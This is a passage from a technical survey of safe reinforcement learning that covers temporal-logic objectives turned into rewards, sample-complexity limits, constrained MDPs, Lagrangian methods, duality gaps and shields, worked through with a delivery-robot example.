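With an automaton, the robot's score is the probability of satisfying the formula. This depends a great deal on how long the run lasts.

| Requirement | Always short route | Always long route | Always wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip: deliver, and never crash | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 |
| One trip: never crash | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1,000 trips: deliver on every trip, and never crash | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0 |
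| Endless run: deliver again and again, and never crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Endless run: never crash | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For one trip, the goal "deliver, and never crash" sends the robot down the long route, which is what the owner wants. The 10 and 6 points don't affect the choice, so the robot would take the long route even if a delivery by the short one earned a million points. There is also no coefficient to tune. The goal must include "deliver" because "never crash" alone keeps the robot at the depot.

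Over an endless run, "never crash" can't rank the two routes. The chance of no crash in n long-route trips is 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.37 after 1,000 trips and approaches zero as n grows. The chance falls faster on the short route, but over an endless run both probabilities are exactly zero. If the formula also requires endless deliveries, every policy has zero probability of satisfying it. Every policy is then optimal, including one that always takes the short route, so a guarantee of finding an optimal policy doesn't rule out any of them.

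If the owner keeps the original formula, F delivered ∧ G ¬crashed, but applies it to an endless run, the best policy is to make one delivery by the long route and then park forever, because the formula requires only one delivery. This policy succeeds with probability 0.999.

Fixing the number of trips avoids the tie. For example, the owner could write a formula that requires the robot to set out on each of 1,000 trips and crash on at most five of them. Always taking the long route satisfies this formula with probability 0.9994, compared with 0.066 for always taking the short one. The automaton would need roughly 6,000 states to track the trip number and the crashes so far. The formula still differs from the owner's requirement, which limits the average number of crashes, and it gives the robot no incentive to take the short route on some trips to earn more.

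### Which automata give a faithful reward

A reward is faithful to a formula if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. A reward for accepting transitions is often not faithful.

In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues proposed a translation based on a Rabin automaton. Such an automaton has one or more pairs, each consisting of a set of good transitions and a set of bad ones. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. Their method picks a pair, rewards its good transitions and penalizes its bad ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, a suitable pair and a large enough penalty will lead the agent to such a policy.

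Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refute this with two small examples. (The ω-regular objectives of the title are a somewhat larger class that includes everything LTL can express.)

One example is a grid of four cells. The agent can rest, or it can move, in which case it goes sideways with probability p and vertically otherwise. It must never enter the cell diagonally opposite the start, and it must eventually settle in one of the two remaining cells. It can do this with certainty by moving once and then resting wherever it lands. But the Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each of the two cells, and the reward uses only one pair. If the agent lands in the cell that doesn't pay, it moves again, and it may enter the forbidden one. If the paying cell lies sideways from the start, the probability V of reaching it safely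 satisfies

V = p + (1 − p)²V

which gives V = 1/(2 − p). At p = ½ this is two thirds, so one run in three enters the forbidden cell. Choosing the other pair does no better at p = ½, since the layout is then symmetrical.

The other example shows that reward measures how often the automaton accepts, while the formula requires only that it accept infinitely often. A policy that is certain to accept once every ten steps has an average reward of 0.1. A second policy accepts at every step on half of its runs and never accepts on the rest, so its average is 0.5. The second policy earns more reward even though it violates the formula half the time. In Hahn and colleagues' example, the agent rejects an action that is certain to satisfy the formula whenever a riskier action has more than an even chance of success.

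Their remedy changes both the automaton and the reward. They use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single set of accepting transitions, so there is no pair to choose. Fully nondeterministic Büchi automata can express every formula, which deterministic ones can't, but they may have to guess what will happen later in the run. A limit-deterministic automaton confines the guessing to an early phase. For F G upright, it guesses when the pendulum has gone up for good, then follows fixed rules. The guess becomes an extra action for the agent to learn. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same type of automaton and calls turning a Rabin condition into a reward "difficult, if not impossible".

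To define the reward, Hahn and colleagues add a state t that a run can never leave. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The agent is rewarded only for being in t. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions is certain to reach t eventually, however rarely it takes them.

A run that accepts only a few times can also reach t by luck, so ζ has to be close to 1. Let a be the probability that a policy satisfies the formula, p_t its probability of reaching t, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final pattern. Then

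a ≤ p_t ≤ a + (1 − ζ)·f

If ζ is close enough to 1, the error is smaller than the gap between the best and next-best policies, and the reward is faithful. For example, the gap between the robot's two routes on one trip is 0.009, so with an f of up to 50, ζ would have to exceed 0.9998. But the designer can't calculate this threshold in advance, because the gap and f both depend on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

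In practice, a low ζ can produce a policy that often fails. Hahn and colleagues trained an agent on a task with two branches. One produced many accepting transitions but ended in failure, while the other produced them only at the end but always succeeded. With ζ near 0, the learned values of the two branches were indistinguishable, so the policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. As ζ approached 1, the success rate jumped to 100 per cent.

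For "deliver again and again, and never crash", the construction breaks the robot's three-way tie. At ζ = 0.99, always taking the long route reaches t with probability 0.91, always taking the short route with 0.50, and waiting with 0. These are the probabilities of reaching a random stopping point, after about 100 deliveries on average, without a crash. The probability of satisfying the formula itself is still zero for all three. The owner may prefer the new objective, but ζ now sets a time horizon, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

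A high ζ also delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99, the agent makes an average of 100 accepting transitions before it receives the reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) provides earlier rewards by using a discounted objective with a biased discount.

### Discounted and average rewards

Alur and colleagues prove that no translation into discounted rewards works without some knowledge of the transition probabilities, even for a goal as simple as F delivered ("eventually delivered").

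Imagine a robot with two ways to reach a customer. One succeeds at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. The other is certain to succeed in the end but has only a 1 per cent chance of arriving at each step. The formula favours the slow way, with a probability of 1 against 0.9. If the reward is 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the discounted values are

fast: 0.9γ = 0.89

slow: 0.01γ/(1 − 0.99γ) = 0.50

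so the agent takes the fast way. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects this, since the slow way is then worth 0.99. But an environment where the slow way is slower still would defeat that γ too. The designer has to fix γ and the rewards before knowing the probabilities, and for every choice there is an environment in which the agent learns the wrong policy. More memory doesn't help. The proof covers rewards that depend on the whole history, and Alur and colleagues extend it to safety properties.

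Many published methods use discounted rewards. For example, Hasanbeig and colleagues give a fixed reward for reaching accepting states and present this as maximising the probability of satisfaction. Alur and colleagues report that rewards of this type do not always preserve the best policy when the discount factor is below 1. Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors, and the policy that maximises their reward also maximises the probability of satisfaction if both factors are close enough to 1. How close they must be again depends on the unknown probabilities.

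Average rewards do better because they aren't discounted over time. For F delivered, a reward machine gives 1 point at every step after the first delivery. For G ¬crashed, it gives 1 point at every step until the first crash and nothing afterwards. In both cases the long-run average equals the probability of satisfying the formula. For goals such as G F charged, Alur and colleagues found that no reward machine that reads only the labels can work in every environment, because it inevitably rewards frequent charging more than rare charging. They left open whether a machine that also reads the states and actions could work.

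Le and colleagues proved that every LTL formula can be translated into rewards. Their machine tracks the state of the automaton and records each transition seen so far. It uses this record to identify loops that would satisfy the formula if followed forever. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows a designated loop, and stops if the agent strays, unless the agent discovers a new transition. The record may be incomplete at first, but a run that repeats a loop forever will almost surely reveal every transition in it.

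If a policy's average reward is within some margin of the best, say, 0.01, its probability of satisfying the goal is also within that margin of the highest possible. The disadvantage is that a machine that must record any possible set of transitions has exponentially many states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough. The theorem assumes finitely many, fully observed states, so it doesn't cover a robot steering by camera through a continuous world.

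### How much experience a formula needs

If a reward is faithful to a formula, a policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula. But for many formulas, no algorithm is guaranteed to find such a policy within a set amount of experience.

The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

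Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has such an algorithm if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. "No crash in the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never crash" and "eventually deliver" do not.

Their argument uses a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p at each attempt, the other leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which is which, and until something happens it can only guess. Any algorithm therefore needs at least

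N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Since p is unknown and can be as small as one likes, no number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms, including Hahn and colleagues' method, and found that the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy kept growing as p shrank.

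Alur and colleagues independently proved the result for safety properties, and they trace it to a lack of robustness. Suppose a simulator shows no crashes on the long route, so "never crash" has probability 1 over an endless run. If the true crash probability is one in a million, that probability is actually 0. An error too small to notice in any reasonable test has changed the score from the highest possible to the lowest. Under a discounted reward, by contrast, a small enough error in the model has only a small effect on a policy's value.

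A designer can get round the theorem in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to use a formula with a fixed horizon, as in the 1,000-trip version of the robot's task. Another is to supply knowledge of the environment, such as a lower limit on every non-zero transition probability. If the designer knows that any route on which the robot can crash has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash on each trip, then a large but finite number of trips without a crash, about 30,000, is enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a route is safe. An algorithm can also report the best ε it has achieved, although this may be 1, which gives no guarantee.

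The remaining option is to replace the formula with a similar objective that is easier to learn. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, show that a PAC guarantee is possible whenever the first H steps of a run determine its score to within ε, for some H that depends on ε. Discounted reward machines meet this condition, and so does Bozkurt and colleagues' objective with its discount factors held fixed. "Never crash" does not, because two runs can be identical for a million steps before one of them crashes. Learning the substitute can therefore come with a finite-sample guarantee, but the best policy for the substitute may not be the best one for the formula.

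Learning is possible if there is no deadline. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/k in round k and a tolerance that shrinks as k grows. With probability 1, all policies after some round are optimal. Nobody can tell when that round has come, so the designer never knows whether the current policy is optimal.

Work since then has not removed this limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) names Le and colleagues' result as the only earlier one of its kind for LTL and develops a more direct approach for goals of the form "eventually reach". Any algorithm for those goals can be turned into one for all of LTL. The guarantee is again asymptotic, so it holds only as experience grows without bound. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives finite sample sizes for a narrower class of goals, in which the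 agent must return to some state again and again under a constraint, if the agent can query a simulator for any state and action. It leaves the extension to general ω-regular goals for future work.

### The highest probability may still be too low

With a faithful reward and enough experience, the agent reaches the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula, which depends on the environment. In one of Hahn and colleagues' test tasks, a small frozen lake where the agent slips, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.823. If the delivery robot's routes got worse, and the long one crashed on 200 trips in 1,000 and the short one on 300, a robot trained on "deliver, and never crash" would still take the long route, because waiting scores 0. An owner who wants to cap the risk has to state the cap separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer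 and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a taxi with a separate reward for fares, where the formula becomes an explicit constraint that the probability of collision must stay below 0.5 per cent.

The formula also doesn't allow any trade-off with reward. The robot would take a third route that crashed 0.99 times per 1,000 trips instead of once, even if each delivery lasted all day and earned almost nothing. With a crash penalty, the robot would at least weigh crashes against earnings.

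The policy also reaches the highest probability of satisfying the goal only after training. During training, Hasanbeig and colleagues use a separate mechanism that draws on the agent's partial knowledge of its surroundings to keep it away from actions that look dangerous.

A formula is easier to read than a table of rewards, and engineers can check a trained policy against it regardless of how the agent learned. The formula may still fail to express what they want, as when a robot can satisfy it by making one delivery and then parking for ever. Proving that the formula was correctly translated into rewards would not reveal this error.

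The labels can also be wrong. The theorems take the labelling function as given, but on a real robot the labels come from a sensor or a classifier. Suppose "crashed" comes from a front bumper that misses 95 per cent of the crashes on the short route, because they are knocks from the side, and the robot carries on and delivers the parcel. The short route then appears to satisfy "deliver, and never crash" with probability 0.9995, against 0.999 for the long one, so the robot takes the short route. It crashes an average of ten times per 1,000 trips, but the automaton records an average of only 0.5 crashes.

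## Explicit constraints: stating the limit and enforcing it

With most of the objectives so far, the designer has to search for a penalty or a risk weight that happens to keep the robot within 5 crashes per 1,000 trips. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), the designer states that limit directly, and can set a separate one for each of several costs. If Cᵢ is the discounted total of the i-th cost over a run, the agent must

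maximise E[G] subject to E[Cᵢ] ≤ dᵢ for every i

Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs showed that a linear program can find the best policy, according to Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta's *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns under limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves it in polynomial time.

### Counting visits

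The unknowns in this program are visits to states. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ·P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of ρ(s, a)·c(s, a). Both are linear in ρ but generally not in the policy, because changing the action in one state can change how often the agent reaches other states.

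Not every list of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The visits to a state must equal the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. If p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, then

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ·Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a)·ρ(s, a)

The planner chooses non-negative numbers ρ(s, a) that satisfy this equation for every state, keep each cost within its limit and make the return as high as possible. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the last step, which is to turn visits back into a policy. In each state, the agent takes action a with probability

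π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b)

and it can do anything in states that it never visits.

A second limit, on battery failures for instance, adds only one more constraint to the linear program. A limit on variance is much harder to handle because it makes the problem NP-hard, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed. The linear program also requires all the transition probabilities and has one unknown for each pair of state and action, so it isn't practical for a robot that steers by camera.

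### The delivery robot at its limit

The delivery robot's occupancy measure is just the share of trips it spends on each choice. With x for the short route and y for the long one, the program is to maximise 9.9x + 5.994y subject to

0.01x + 0.001y ≤ 0.005

x + y ≤ 1, with x and y at least 0

These limits enclose a four-sided region, and a linear program always has a solution at a corner.

| Policy at the corner | Expected reward per trip | Expected crashes per 1,000 trips |
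|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the long route | 5.994 | 1 |
| Short route on half of trips, otherwise wait | 4.95 | 5 |
| Short route on 4/9 of trips, long route on 5/9 | 7.73 | 5 |

The best policy is the last one, the mixture that no penalty coefficient could single out.

The limit also holds when circumstances change, provided the planner knows about the change. With a crash penalty of 500, the robot broke the limit as soon as short-route deliveries became worth 12 points, whereas with the constraint it keeps the same mixture of routes. If repairs lower the short route's crash probability to 0.006, the robot takes that route on 80 per cent of trips and still crashes 5 times per 1,000 trips.

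### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that makes no random choices, but a CMDP may not. The delivery robot's best non-random policy is to take the long route every time, which leaves four-fifths of the crash allowance unused. The robot can use the rest only by taking the short route on some trips. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023) prove that, under mild conditions, a problem with undiscounted costs and J constraints has a solution that mixes at most J + 1 non-random policies, so one constraint requires at most two.

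Efroni and colleagues point out that the Bellman recursion may also fail, since the best action in a state can depend on how much of the crash allowance the agent uses elsewhere. Suppose that on half of all days the robot gets a different job with no risk of a crash. A limit of 5 crashes per 1,000 jobs then allows 10 crashes per 1,000 deliveries, so the robot should take the short route on every delivery.

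The limit holds on average over all trips, but on the short route the robot's crash rate is still twice the limit, and nearly nine-tenths of its crashes happen there. People who live beside that route might object that safer trips on the other road don't reduce their risk. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) describe the same problem more generally, noting that the best policy for a CMDP may mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly cautious behaviour.

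### The Lagrangian method

When the state space is too large for a linear program or the transition probabilities are unknown, most researchers use a Lagrange multiplier λ. It acts as a penalty coefficient that the algorithm adjusts during training. The Lagrangian of a policy is

E[G] − λ·(E[C] − d)

For a fixed λ, the last part, λd, is a constant, so maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The algorithm repeats these steps:

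1. Train a policy on the reward r − λc, starting with λ = 0.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d)), where η is a step size.

λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit, which pushes the next policy toward lower cost, and falls when the policy stays below the limit. The designer has to supply the limit and a cost signal, but not transition probabilities.

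For the delivery robot, take η = 20,000 and assume that the training in step 1 is perfect. The short route exceeds the limit by 0.005 crashes a trip, so each round on it raises λ by 100. The long route is 0.004 below the limit, so each round on it lowers λ by 80. The robot takes the short route while λ climbs from 0 to 400, and switches to the long route at 500 because the switching price is 434. From then on, λ repeats the sequence

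500, 420, 520, 440, 360, 460, 380, 480, 400

The robot takes the short route in the four rounds where λ is below 434 and the long route in the other five. Averaged over the cycle, this is exactly the best policy, but no single round produces it. If training stops at λ = 420, the owner gets a robot that always takes the short route and crashes 10 times per 1,000 trips. A smaller step size reduces the swings in λ, but the robot still alternates between the two routes.

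One remedy is to keep all the policies and draw one at random for each run. Another is to change the objective so that the policy responds smoothly to λ. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) add a bonus for random behaviour, like the one in soft actor-critic, and a term that pulls λ towards zero. They prove that, with both terms, the latest policy converges to a solution of the modified problem, and that the error in the original problem is small if the extra terms are small. When the bonus has a temperature of 1, the delivery robot no longer jumps from one route to the other at λ = 434. At λ = 458 it takes the short route on about 45 per cent of trips and crashes 5 times per 1,000.

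### Zero duality gap

The Lagrangian method searches for the best λ, which is a different problem from finding the best policy within the limit. Let U(λ) be the highest Lagrangian that any policy reaches at a given λ ≥ 0. A policy that meets the limit has E[C] − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its return. U(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best return within the limit for every λ. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best return within the limit.

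For the delivery robot, U(0) is 9.9, U(1,000) is 9.994, and the lowest bound is U(434) = 7.73. The best mixture also has a return of 7.73, so the gap is zero. If the robot could not randomise, its best return within the limit would be 5.994, the lowest bound would still be 7.73, and the gap would be 1.74.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for discounted CMDPs, including those with continuous states and actions, if all rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The delivery robot satisfies Slater's condition because the long route leads to only one crash per 1,000 trips. A total ban on crashes would not satisfy it, because no policy can have a crash rate below zero.

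Their proof is about how the best return changes with the constraint level. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two levels gives the occupancy measure of a policy with the average return and the average cost. The best return at the level halfway between them is therefore at least the average of the two best returns. This makes the curve of best returns concave, and a classic theorem of convex analysis then gives a zero gap. For the delivery robot, the best return rises in a straight line from 5.994 at 1 crash per 1,000 trips to 9.9 at 10 crashes. The slope is 434 points per crash, the same as the best multiplier.

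The theorem is useful because the search for λ is convex, unlike the search for a policy, and has only as many unknowns as there are limits. But the theorem only shows that two best values are equal, and knowing the right multiplier is not always enough to recover the right policy. Computing U(λ) also requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, which an algorithm can usually do only approximately. Paternain and colleagues prove that their version of the Lagrangian method gets close to the best value if each round's policy is within a fixed error of the best one for that round's λ.

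The gap can reappear when the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) study agents that know only a range of possible models and must meet the limit under the worst of them. They construct a two-state, two-action task with a strictly positive gap. The earlier proof fails because the policy that reproduces the average of two others depends on the transition probabilities, so in general no single policy reproduces that average for every model in the range.

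The delivery robot's task is too simple for this to happen. If the short route's crash probability could be anything from 0.01 to 0.02, the robot would plan for 0.02 and take that route on 21 per cent of trips. For longer tasks, Ma and colleagues propose a method without multipliers, adapted from an algorithm that raises the reward while the limits are met and lowers the cost when they aren't. They prove that their method finds an approximately optimal policy within the limits under certain conditions, including a small enough range of models. They also note that the Lagrangian method may still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive.

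### Limits on the probability and the severity of harm

A designer can express a limit on the probability of harm as an ordinary CMDP limit by choosing a suitable cost. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, end the run when the agent enters an error state and assign a cost of 1 at that point. The total cost of a run is then 1 or 0, so its average is the probability of an error. If the run has to continue after an accident, the designer can add a marker to the state that records whether an accident has happened, and assign the cost only to the first one.

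This works only if the cost has no discount. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 300 would count as about a twentieth of an accident. The reward may still need a discount, and then r − λc is no longer an ordinary discounted reward. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore learn the return and the risk separately and combine them when choosing actions. They gradually give the return more weight until the risk exceeds the threshold. The method is a heuristic that needs no model. It looks only for non-random policies, so it could not find the delivery robot's mixture of routes. *Overcoming the challenges of reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis, derives explicit gradients for limits on probability, so that an agent can train on them directly.

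A limit on CVaR caps the average cost over the worst runs. Of the two warehouse robots described earlier, one has a single scrape on every run and the other has 100 scrapes on one run in 100. Over the worst 5 per cent of runs, the first averages 1 scrape per run and the second averages 20, so a CVaR limit between those values would allow the first and rule out the second. For the delivery robot, which can crash only once per trip, a CVaR limit is equivalent to the owner's limit, since 5 crashes per 1,000 trips is an average of 0.1 over the worst 5 per cent.

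CVaR is not linear in the occupancy measure, so the linear program no longer applies. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles a family of risk measures that includes CVaR by splitting the problem into an outer search over variables that describe the risk measure and an inner search for the best policy given those variables. The method was the first of its kind guaranteed to reach an optimum, although the guarantee applies only to agents that store a separate value for every state and action.

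Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow the designer to limit the average of almost any function of the total cost. An example is the average excess over a budget b:

E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ ε

With a budget of one scrape per run, the first warehouse robot has an average excess of 0 and the second an average of 0.99. The agent's best next action depends on how much of the budget it has used, so the state must include the cost so far. This running total is the "stock" that Ávila Pires and colleagues used for risk-sensitive objectives. The algorithm adjusts λ as before, with the average excess in place of the average cost. Because the budget is an input to the policy, the owner can change it later without retraining. In a simulated driving task, an agent with a limit on its average cost sometimes exceeded twice its budget, while one with a limit on the excess rarely went over budget and earned only slightly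 less reward.

### Limits in every state

The strictest limits apply to every run. Wachi and colleagues distinguish a total cost that must stay within a budget with probability 1 from a cost that must stay within a limit at every step. Costs are never negative, so the total stays within budget exactly when no step costs more than what is left of the budget. If the state records the remaining budget, a limit on the whole run becomes a limit on each step, with a threshold that falls as the agent uses up the budget.

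To respect such a limit, the agent has to look ahead. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it is too late to brake. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains an agent to predict how likely it is to break a limit later. The agent maximises reward while staying safe where it can; otherwise it takes the safest available course and returns to safety if possible. It learns these predictions from experience, without needing a model in advance, so it can rely on them only to the extent that they are accurate.

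### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that are too dangerous. The strict version works from a temporal-logic formula such as G ¬crashed and blocks any action that could lead to a violation. Because it acts from the first step, it offers a guarantee during training that the Lagrangian method cannot. But a shield can enforce only safety properties, such as never crashing. It can't make the robot deliver, because no single action violates "eventually deliver".

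In a random environment, a strict shield may leave the agent with nothing to do. Jansen and colleagues therefore allow some risk. They first learn how the other vehicles or robots in the environment behave and use this to build an MDP. A model checker, a program that tests a system against a formula, then computes for each action the lowest probability of a later violation. If that probability is v(a) for action a and v* for the safest action, the shield allows a only when

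δ·v(a) ≤ v*

The shield blocks nothing at δ = 0 and allows only the safest actions at δ = 1. The designer can change δ at any time.

For the delivery robot, waiting has v* = 0, so any δ above 0 blocks both routes. If the robot has to make a delivery, the long route is the safest action, with v* = 0.001, and the shield blocks the short route once δ exceeds 0.1. This rule compares each action with the safest alternative and does not cap the risk. If the long route crashed on 200 trips in 1,000 and the short one on 300, the shield would still allow the long route at any δ, because it would be the safest way to deliver. Small risks can also add up, since v(a) is the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action, but the agent may instead take another slightly risky one.

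Shields require the most advance knowledge of all these methods. The model can omit rewards and anything else that doesn't affect safety, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller in the experiments by Jansen and colleagues. But it must include every hazard, because the validity of the computed probabilities depends entirely on the model's quality.

Blocking actions can also prevent the agent from discovering the best policy. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, gives an example on a 4 × 4 grid where the agent may move right only after two consecutive moves up, so it can never try moving right from the lower two rows. A ban on two consecutive moves to the right is less harmful, because the agent can still try every action in every state by arriving in a different way. Chen proves exactly when an agent under a restriction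 can still find the optimal policy, for known environments without randomness. However, that policy is optimal for the problem without the restriction, so it may break the rule that the agent followed during training.

### Limits that no policy can meet

An explicit constraint guarantees that the optimal policy is safe only if some policy can meet the limit. Suppose the owner insists on a delivery attempt every trip and lowers the limit to 0.5 crashes per 1,000 trips. Even on the long route, the robot crashes once per 1,000 trips. With η = 20,000, λ then rises by 10 every round without end, and the robot takes the long route but keeps breaking the limit. Paternain and colleagues likewise find that the multiplier becomes infinite when the problem has no solution. Steady growth in λ is a useful warning that the limit may be impossible to meet, although slow training can look much the same.

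Many algorithms cap λ, which hides this warning. A cap can also be too low. With a cap of 300, the delivery robot would stay on the short route permanently, even under the original limit. To choose a safe cap, the designer needs to know how much room the limit leaves. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the relevant bound in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*. If some policy stays below the limit by a margin θ, the best multiplier is at most the difference between the best return possible within the limit and that policy's return, divided by θ. For the delivery robot's long route, this bound is 1.736/0.004, or 434.

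A tight limit also makes learning slower. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) considers tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per run. If the final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount ε, learning takes on the order of SAH³/ε² runs, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is no more than it takes without a limit. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the guarantee requires SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) runs, where ζ is the room the limit leaves. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, that is 10,000 times as many runs.

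### Why training overshoots the limit

Even when the limit is achievable, trained agents often exceed it. In the 2025 MIT doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng attributes this to the way CMDP algorithms update the policy. Each update seeks the highest reward that the limit allows, which pushes the policy towards the boundary. The algorithm estimates the boundary from a limited number of runs, so the policy often crosses it.

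These errors can be large. If the delivery robot's true crash rate is 8 per 1,000 trips, a batch of 1,000 trips still has a 19 per cent chance of containing five crashes or fewer. An algorithm that compares many policies and keeps the most rewarding one that appears safe will tend to select policies that were lucky in testing.

Feng's algorithm considers the risk of a violation in each update and focuses on staying within the limit when a violation is likely. It had up to 99 per cent fewer violations than leading methods and performed similarly on the task. A simpler precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. If the delivery robot aims for 3 crashes per 1,000 trips, it has some room for error but earns about 0.87 fewer points per trip.

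A second cause is delay, because the multiplier λ changes only after the agent has broken the limit and may take many rounds to become large enough. By then the policy may be far over the limit, and λ may continue to rise after the policy has recovered. Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that acts as soon as the policy exceeds the limit and is stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy. They prove that the correction does not change the solutions of the original problem. But their convergence result covers only approximate stationary points, where small changes bring no further improvement, so it does not guarantee the best policy.

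### Violations that cancel out

Some published guarantees appear to cover training but allow a careful episode to make up for a dangerous one. If policy k has expected cost Jₖ, there are two ways to add up its violations over K episodes:

signed total: Σₖ (Jₖ − d)

total excess: Σₖ max(0, Jₖ − d)

In its nine-round cycle, the delivery robot exceeds the limit by 5 crashes per 1,000 trips in each of four rounds and stays 4 below it in each of the other five. The signed total for the cycle is zero, but the total excess, which counts only the rounds over the limit, grows with every cycle because the robot keeps breaking the limit.

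Efroni and colleagues drew attention to this difference in 2020. They proved that algorithms based on linear programming keep the total excess to the order of √K, so the average excess per episode shrinks to zero. For Lagrangian algorithms, they could bound only the signed total, in which safer episodes offset violations. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write that they do not consider such compensation safe in practice. As an example, Müller and colleagues (2024) note that driving too cautiously in one episode doesn't help if the vehicle crashed into a wall in the previous one.

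Later work has closed much of this gap for tasks with finitely many states and actions. The 2023 paper bounded the total excess at order √K, but its algorithm was slow to run. The 2024 paper used a more efficient algorithm, but its bound was K^0.93. Ignoring constants, the resulting bound on the average excess per episode is still 38 per cent of its initial value after a million episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) achieved √K with an efficient algorithm, which reduces that figure to 0.1 per cent.

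Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, tighten the limit early in training, when the agent knows least, and relax it as the agent learns. The total excess then stays almost constant however long training lasts, and the latest policy also converges, but the agent loses more reward during training than under the √K methods. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the limit with a margin, and the algorithm requires the size of that margin to cap λ.

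Even when the total excess is almost constant, it is not zero, and most of it may fall in the first episodes. Zhou and colleagues say that their bounds "do not imply per-episode safety during learning". They also distinguish the policies that the algorithm returns from those that the agent carries out, which include random exploration. For the returned policies, the total excess is of order √K. For the policies the agent carries out, which are the ones that can cause damage, their bound is K^(7/8). To keep every policy within the limit from the first episode, the agent needs prior knowledge of the environment, as in the method of Vignola and colleagues.

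### Neural networks

The zero-gap theorem assumes that the agent can choose any policy, but a neural network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state, the duality gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), so it is small for a flexible enough network. The bound also grows with the multiplier for a slightly tighter limit, so it is weakest for tasks where tightening the safety limit sacrifices the most reward.

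They tested this in a grid world with two bridges, where the shorter path crossed an unsafe bridge that the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. The agent learned to use the safe bridge. When they forced groups of neighbouring cells to share action probabilities, the gap widened, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn the task.

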